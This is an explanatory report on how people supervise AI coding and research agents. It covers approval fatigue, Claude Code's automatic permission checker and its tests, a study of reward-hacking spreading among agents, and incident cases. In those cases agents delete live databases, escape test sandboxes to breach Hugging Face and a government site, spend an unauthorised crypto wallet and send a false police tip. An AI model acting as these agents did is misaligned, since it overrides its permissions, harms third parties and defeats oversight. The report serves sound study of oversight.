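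The available records suggest that total supervision may have risen, though none of them measures hours. Because human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, Anthropic's staff would have sent more messages in total only if they ran more than about 1.5 times as many sessions. The company's sample can't show whether they did. Anthropic does report that its engineers merged 67% more code changes per day after it adopted Claude Code. If sessions had grown at the same rate, total messages would have risen by about 10%.

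If OpenAI's researchers handed agents at least 43% more two-to-four-hour tasks in October than in March, as they probably did, the number of those tasks that needed help or failed grew. In mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work in the research organisation. By October, they were working 5.7 for each researcher, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. But some of that growth must come from longer tasks, which may need few extra checks.

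Agents have also taken over some of the work of helping colleagues. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer technical questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help people troubleshoot experiments. A full account of the human work would subtract the hours saved by the people who give this help from the hours researchers spend on supervision.

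Code for other people to review is accumulating too. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 changes made to the public code of OpenAI's Codex from April 2025 to June 2026, and had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. If reviewing code took a tenth as long as writing it by hand, one such day would create more than 2.4 hours of work for a reviewer.

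Harder tasks can also require reviewers with rarer skills. In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with versions that a computer can check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Far fewer people can find a wrong sign in a research proof than can tell whether an agent has booked the right flight. In mathematics, programs that verify each step of a proof could remove much of that burden.

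The extra supervision might still be worthwhile if it leads to more progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also doesn't measure how many hours people spent supervising the agents.

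### Buyers who keep the approval step

Better agents reduce supervision only if the people in charge let them work with less of it, and many don't. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, but 63% of respondents rarely or never let an agent finish a task without human intervention. With nearly twice as many users, total supervision time would have risen by about a quarter even if each user had needed a third less time than a year before.

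Some buyers became more cautious during 2026. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks companies whether agents may change live systems without human review if the change passes automated checks. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents allowed this for some changes or were preparing to within a year. By August, the figure had fallen to 56%, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

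A fall this large in one month could simply mean that different people answered. The two surveys used separate, self-selected groups, and the August group had only 140 respondents, including some whose organisations didn't use autonomous agents. Senior buyers made up more of the August group, but this doesn't explain the fall, which was even larger among them, from 88% to 61%. The survey doesn't show why opinions changed, but the buyers had some reason for caution. Among August respondents whose organisations tested agents or other AI features before deploying them, 61% said that in the past year at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed.

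Keeping the approval step doesn't guarantee that anyone has time for it. When VentureBeat asked in August which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, human review was the most common answer, at 30%. But most respondents chose something else, so reviewers may fall further behind.

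## Whether people catch agents' errors, and whether automated checks do better

A reviewer with enough time may still miss an agent's errors. Researchers who study how people work with machines have argued since the 1980s that people are bad at watching automation that usually works. Anthropic now agrees about approval requests, and has made a software check the standard replacement for them in Claude Code. Anthropic and the researchers differ over what people should do instead.

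### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over much of the control. Engineers automated what they could because they considered human operators unreliable, then left the operators to watch the automation and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both monitoring and taking over.

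A supervisor's attention is the first thing to fail. Earlier experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write a log is a classic way to keep them alert, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" on an agent's requests can become just as mechanical.

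An operator who rarely controls the plant by hand also loses skill, though more slowly, and then has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. The operator also has to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A programmer whose agent works alone for two hours and then asks for a decision has had no such preparation.

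More practice wouldn't solve every problem. If a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person who has to judge those decisions has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. People who run an agent while doing something else are usually in this position. Experts become complacent too, and simple practice doesn't fix it. People also follow faulty advice from a machine, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Training and instructions don't prevent this, and it affects teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer may help less than a firm expects.

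Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply these ideas to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that a long run of routine requests teaches people to decide quickly and by habit. They also argue that supervisors get less practice at the job because the agent does the work, and so have weaker judgement when a request matters.

They add a risk that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers may train agents on users' approvals, and tired users tend to approve whatever reads well. Training could then reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later users even less likely to look closely. The worry is plausible, but they present it as a potential feedback loop and don't measure it.

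The evidence that attention falls is much stronger than the evidence that supervising agents erodes skill. For the claim about skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. That is a reason adapting might be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

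### What a supervisor needs

Passi and Singh say an effective supervisor must know what the agent can and can't do, and be able to observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and intervene in time. They argue that developers put most of their effort into intervention, because adding a confirmation button is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent has done.

An example from the computational biology laboratory they visited shows why a button isn't enough. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or swinging forward. The lead researcher could quickly check the data by plotting the left and right front legs and seeing whether they alternated. But Python starts numbering from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages without allowing for this shifts every label by one frame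 of video. The code still runs and the plot still looks right.

To catch that error, a supervisor has to know that the two languages count differently and see that the agent moved data from one to the other. Being able to stop the agent doesn't help a supervisor who hasn't noticed the error. A supervisor with enough control could prevent it by specifying the numbering in the instructions.

Detailed instructions have drawbacks too. The laboratory's staff debated how much of the scientific method to write into the agent's task. With short instructions, the agent had to guess and did slightly worse. Long instructions cost more to run, and the staff worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the task, leaving the agent little to do but assemble it. That would have spoiled the staff's test of the agents. An ordinary user who wrote such instructions would be doing much of the work before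 delegating it.

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report from a 2025 research seminar, names similar conditions and adds that supervisors must have the right intentions. A programmer who has to deliver a feature by Friday has a reason to approve whatever keeps the agent moving. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that the person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. That is reasonable for a large payment, but a firm could hardly assign a second person to approve every command.

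These sources agree partly because they share an author, Passi, who also worked on the interviews with programmers by Dhanorkar and colleagues, described earlier. Anthropic's usage data come from outside this group, but the company has an interest in the question. It published its approval figures in posts promoting auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, and evidence that people approve almost everything strengthens the case for replacing approval requests with software.

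### What users do when an agent asks

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's announcement in August 2026. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans agents present, 13 times the rate for single actions. Part of the reason must be that a plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one simply because another approach seems better. But a plan also gives the user more information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of asking for approval and finds that the most common approval request, a raw command on a single line, is among the least informative.

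A short command can do more than is apparent to the person approving it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a request that didn't make clear what would happen to the files. Because the study starts from reports of trouble, it can't be used to estimate how often approvals go wrong, but it does show that some people stop reading requests and others can't tell what they are approving even when they read them.

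By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point told it to stop asking about commands or had bypassed permissions, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with no permission checks. Without an automatic check, the agent would therefore often have had no check on its actions.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy is more encouraging about experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

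The interruptions are only weak evidence that users catch errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Beginners who approve each step can also refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some of the rise in interruptions may come from users losing that option when they stop approving each step. Nobody counted the errors that passed without an interruption.

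The agent stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of these cases, and to request approval for an action in only 11%. Such questions can prevent a misunderstanding, but they can't reveal a mistake that the agent hasn't detected. Claude also assigned the reasons in both lists, so the percentages are approximate.

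Among the actions Anthropic sampled from its customers' applications, people were involved in some way in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but 67% of those on complex ones. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, even if the user would prefer to.

### How Claude Code's automatic check works

Auto mode screens both what the agent reads and what it does. Web pages and files can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, an attack called prompt injection. A detector scans pages and files before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

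A second AI model then checks the agent's actions before they happen, except for reading files and editing them within the project, which change nothing or are easy to undo. The checker first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it runs a slower second check, reasoning about whether the user authorised that particular step.

For instance, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old copies of the code), and the agent starts deleting copies on a server that colleagues share. The check blocks the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It considers the user's messages and the agent's actions but ignores the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation can't get an action approved.

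When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, uses a similar check. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted at least once. Someone who has ten such chats a day would see interruptions in three or four of them a week. By comparison, Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of requests a day under manual approval.

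### The tests behind the new default

The new default took effect on several plans on 14 August 2026 and applied to interactive sessions on every plan by mid-November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Four tests measured how much the check misses.

| What the test used | Who ran it | What got past auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions | Anthropic | 17% |
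| A dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 paid testers | A research vendor, for Anthropic | 11% (people missed 86%) |
| Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | None |

The first row comes from an earlier version of the check and is the only one based on unplanned behaviour by real agents. Because the check missed nine of only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

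Anthropic could have missed fewer of the 52 cases by accepting more false alarms. The quick first decision alone missed 6.6% of them, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second look cut false alarms to 0.4%, so an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions would have four blocked instead of 85. Anthropic evidently judged that users would not put up with 85, and the habits described above suggest it was right.

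The second row compares people and software most directly. Testers worked on a coding exercise in a special environment. The vendor replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, but never ran the command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands.

People stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Combining auto mode with an inattentive person would have given a catch rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone and 13.6% for the person alone.

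Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it could be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner and may have been less careful from the start. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working on somebody else's exercise and would lose nothing if a database disappeared. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure probably doesn't apply exactly to an engineer working on her employer's payment system, but she would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the software.

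Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. They may keep manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage.

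The outside tests were narrower. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied attacks that Anthropic used to strengthen the check, then tried others that Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened check caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement went beyond the examples. Trajectory Labs' result provides the least evidence about auto mode, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every attack themselves. With all permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, which left the check hardly any to stop.

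### What the check leaves undone

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded the next day. He accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, and that auto mode is a better solution. But he pointed out that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He was also unconvinced that Anthropic had solved prompt injection, and wanted more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

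Willison's first objection becomes more serious as people use agents more. A person who misses 86% of dangerous actions lets through about eight times as many as a check that misses 11%. If automatic approval leads a firm to run eight times as much agent work, roughly as many dangerous actions get through as before. Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage from a dangerous action whether or not anyone spots it, but it takes more effort. Anthropic says users have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

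Independent tests have begun to appear. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services, each with a fixed set of things the agent may touch. It mainly finds that checks work better when the authorised scope is explicit, which is consistent with Anthropic's account of why its own check fails. Users can make the scope explicit by naming the job they want cancelled instead of asking the agent to cancel "my job".

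Auto mode also leaves Bainbridge's takeover problem unsolved. After repeated blocks, Claude Code passes the decision to a user who may not have looked at the session for an hour. The paid testers judged ordinary requests during work they were already doing, so their results don't measure how well people handle these rarer, harder ones. Users will also have had the least practice lately with high-stakes changes to live systems, which Anthropic still wants them to review themselves.

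### Where to spend human attention

A firm that deploys agents can ask people to approve every action, approve only irreversible ones, review finished work or check a sample of it. The table below compares how much work each option takes for a hypothetical team whose agents complete 100 tasks a week, each with 50 actions. In this example, 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated in its February study.

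| What people check | Number a week | Time for each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 5,000 | 10 seconds | 13.9 |
| Irreversible actions only | 40 | 2 minutes | 1.3 |
| Every finished result | 100 | 12 minutes | 20 |
| One result in ten | 10 | 12 minutes | 2 |

Requiring a person to approve every action could in principle stop any harmful step, including one that leaves no trace in the result. At ten seconds per action, this takes nearly 14 hours a week, and ten seconds is about long enough to read a command but not to work out its effects. It also does little to catch faulty reasoning, because a wrong analysis can consist entirely of harmless steps.

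Approving only irreversible actions costs a tenth as much and allows 12 times as long for each decision. The person sees about eight requests a day, so the fatigue that seems to set in after 50 should rarely arise. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that works this way. Agents can read data and edit files in the user's project freely, but must ask before they change files elsewhere or submit a large computing job. Users can switch off requests for routine commands, but not for submitting a job.

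The weakness of this option is that somebody has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. It also misses errors that are easy to undo but go unnoticed, such as a wrong formula in a sales forecast. And the 0.8% is an average across many uses. An agent that answers customers may send an irreversible message in every conversation, and the company using it can't have a person approve every message without losing the speed it wanted.

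Reviewing finished work catches wrong formulas, missing features and misunderstood instructions if the reviewer knows the subject. It comes too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database. It takes the most effort of the options here, and reviewers also become complacent. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 programmers, nearly all of them highly experienced. Their most common worry about coding agents, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

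Those programmers mostly wanted something between constantly approving the agent's work and checking it once at the end. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. A check-in halfway through can save a reviewer from reading 2,000 lines built on a wrong assumption. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work before presenting the related changes, because a person can judge them better together.

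Checking a random sample of results takes little work, and it works for mistakes that keep happening. Suppose that five of the team's 100 results each week contain the same fault. A reviewer who checks ten at random each week, and who recognises the fault on sight, has about a 42% chance of catching it in the first week and an 88% chance of catching it within four weeks. By then there have been about 20 faulty results, and most have reached whoever relies on them. A sample of this size is nearly useless for finding an error that occurs once in 10,000 results.

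The sensible combination that would take this team the least work is an automatic check on all actions, human approval for the irreversible ones, and human checks on a sample of results. People would spend about three hours a week on this. Work that nobody can easily correct later, such as a tax filing or a change to a payment system, also needs a full review. The proposal to end human code review would remove that full review for most software. This is a bigger change than replacing approval requests, because a reviewer has to recognise plausible mistakes, while the software in Anthropic's tests had to recognise dangerous commands.

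A firm can also measure how attentive its own reviewers are by planting known errors in agents' output and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and Anthropic's vendor did essentially the same. If a reviewer misses most of the errors, the firm can arrange a break, a change of task or more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A few planted errors a month should measure attention without undermining that trust. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results to judge performance.

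### Whether a correction lasts

After catching an error, users often add a rule to the agent's standing instructions to keep it from repeating the mistake. Shukla and colleagues ran a small test of written rules that told Claude Code to check in before making certain kinds of change. Across two short tasks, an AI judge counted four changes that needed a check-in, and Claude Code stopped for two of them. The researchers' own program, which learns from a user's past approvals and refusals, stopped for all four and for two others that didn't need it. The test covered only 11 changes, so it shows that written rules can fail but not how often they do.

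Corrections become harder when agents work in teams and read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. In the basic set-up, an agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed only to pass the test, which its instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

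Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It was excellent by the usual measure, approving only one cheat in 172. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where later agents could learn from them how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one (34%) went on to cheat. Agents copied an identical cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, so the label still made a difference.

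Correcting an acceptance afterwards reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record noted that an audit had reversed the decision. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second warning.

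The habit persisted within a conversation but mostly didn't pass to a fresh agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This suggests that the extra cheating came mostly from what the agents had read. A supervisor who finds a cheat should therefore repair the faulty test, remove the rejected code from where other agents can read it, and start the next task with a fresh agent.

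Vaid's agents faced a test they couldn't pass without cheating, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages don't predict how often this happens at work. Agents can also start cheating without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a study in which 100 agents collaborated on mathematical proofs. The system copied every submission that passed its grader into a library that all the agents could study, so any cheat that passed would have become an example for the rest.

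Whether agents copy a cheat also depends heavily on the model. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, while most agents running on one of OpenAI's models copied it. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A firm that replaces the model behind its agents would have to test again whether they copy rejected work.

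## What incidents have taught developers and users

The case for iterative deployment depends on firms learning from incidents, meaning events in which an agent caused harm or took an unauthorised action that could have done so. In the best-documented cases, customers quickly noticed when an agent destroyed their data, but developers often took weeks or months to discover what agents had done in internal tests.

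### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin noticed the loss himself and complained publicly on 18 July.

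The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't get the data back. According to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, he could have restored it from a backup. The app was only a demonstration, but he lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and the live app, so a mistake during an experiment could destroy real data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied two days after Lemkin's post. SFist (2025) reported that he offered a refund and announced that Replit was separating development databases from live ones and making it easier to undo changes. Replit now tells users that its agent can't modify the live database. But publishing an app still applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, so if the agent deletes a table during development and the user publishes without noticing, the live table is deleted too.

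A similar failure did more damage on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 a routine job that it was supposed to do in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, from a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions.

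The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups that PocketOS could see. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane says he was at his computer when he started getting texts because systems were going down. Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway, the company that hosted the database. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered all the data.

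### What each company changed

Railway made the clearest changes. Its website already let people undo a deletion within 48 hours, but when a program sent the same instruction, Railway deleted the data immediately. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab announced on Railway's behalf that the 48-hour delay now applies to both kinds of deletion, and that Railway also delays deleting the backups.

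Crane had asked instead for a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself. An undo period is probably better for most deletions because it doesn't rely on someone reading a request carefully at the right moment, though someone must still notice the loss within 48 hours. Crane noticed almost at once, but a company that opens an archive once a month might not miss it until the data is permanently gone.

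Crane also wrote that every Railway token gave complete access. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the company's site didn't make it obvious which one to choose, and promised only to look at this again. The undo period limits the damage from a careless deletion, but an agent with a powerful token could still read private data or change settings.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement comparable to Railway's. Cursor now checks its agents' actions automatically, but it's unclear whether this is related to the incident. Cursor also had an earlier warning. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a critical bug.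 Crane was an angry customer collecting evidence against a supplier, but that case resembles his own because PocketOS had also relied on written rules that the agent ignored.

Crane contacted lawyers and advised other Railway customers to check their tokens and keep backups elsewhere. His post, written about 30 hours after the deletion, announced no changes to PocketOS's own practices. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, at least one other customer reported adding a separate backup after reading Crane's post.

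### The Hugging Face breach

The other incidents happened while developers were testing, training or using their agents internally. Some of these agents lacked the safeguards of released products, and some had instructions to attack computer systems, so the incidents are a poor guide to what a customer's agent would do. They are better evidence of how closely developers watch agents before release, when staged release is supposed to catch problems with little harm done.

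The most serious incident began when OpenAI tested whether models could find and exploit security weaknesses. In July 2026, agents taking these tests escaped their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. A letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), signed by 15 state attorneys general, described the agents' aim as stealing an answer key to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring.

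Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the harm described in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. It had missed several earlier signs:

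- **12 May.** Agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI.
- **Late May.** An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the agents but decided that the test didn't need to stop.
- **4 July.** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

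In this case people saw part of the problem but misjudged how serious it was. Having too much data to review may have contributed. The attorneys general cited reports that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data these produced. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitors for agents' written reasoning weren't running on these tests.

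OpenAI's investigation suggested that training was also a cause. Agents had learned to exploit weaknesses in their environments when their intended tools failed, and they were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent copied the answer to its task and got credit for solving it. Fixing the flaw in the test environment would not remove that habit.

After the breach, OpenAI paused some work on its models and delayed the release of Astra. By October it had extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation, and blocked live internet access during both.

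### A wiki and a government website

OpenAI learned of another incident during the summer but didn't announce it. Its agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers reconstructed the episode and published their account on 4 September, nearly 16 weeks after the posts began in mid-May.

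Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it hadn't disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That is a poor reason, because people need to know about similar incidents to tell whether a problem keeps recurring. Five days after the researchers' report, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

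The incident led OpenAI to change its policy. Later in September, the company said it would regularly track and disclose unwanted behaviour, starting with six reports (ABC News, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026).

In a third case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get restricted data from one Australian government body, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened from documents released to parliament:

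- The agent entered the site on 19 June.
- OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after searching records of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, another 29 days later, it emailed a public inbox for security tips.
- The agency's staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived.

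The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after the date given in the documents. He said it happened on 18 July, about a month later than that date. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the agent accessed no personal information, and a minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". The government closed the site and moved the data to more secure systems. It also began to investigate why its own security agencies hadn't noticed the breach, so OpenAI wasn't the only organisation with poor monitoring.

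### OpenAI's 19 cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest cases all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

In one of these, on 26 June, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers hadn't given it. OpenAI found out in September, at least 67 days later. In its written reasoning, the agent had considered whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. That agent had also considered whether this was ethical. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning and alerted a person at such moments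 might have caught both cases early.

Software that grades agents' work can miss misconduct too. OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the hospital agent's answers correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag how the agent got the data. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a grader model itself tried to submit fraudulent reports on what it had found.

OpenAI disclosed that last case within ten days. A list published in mid-October can include an October incident only if somebody found it quickly, so this doesn't necessarily mean that detection has improved. If ten incidents happened every month and each took three months to find, a list published on 16 October would have ten for each month up to June, about five for July and none afterwards, even though nothing had improved. So the concentration of cases in May and June doesn't show that agents have behaved better since.

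### Anthropic's false police tip

Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. One model uploaded malicious software to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

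The misleading instructions are only a partial excuse, because when Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 9 October involved more everyday work. In a test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude submitted a message claiming to have seen someone who matched the killer's description, although the site didn't give one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, create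 accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to fill in forms.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of the false tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They then found that their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so the main harm was to public trust. A more believable message could have wasted detectives' time or distressed the victim's family.

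According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), the report also covered Claude's attempts to get around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It is changing Claude's training and has suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

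### How long it took to find out

The table compares the main cases. "Noticing" means that the company using the agent, or its customer, realised what the agent had done.

| Incident | Time until noticing | Time from noticing to telling those affected | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
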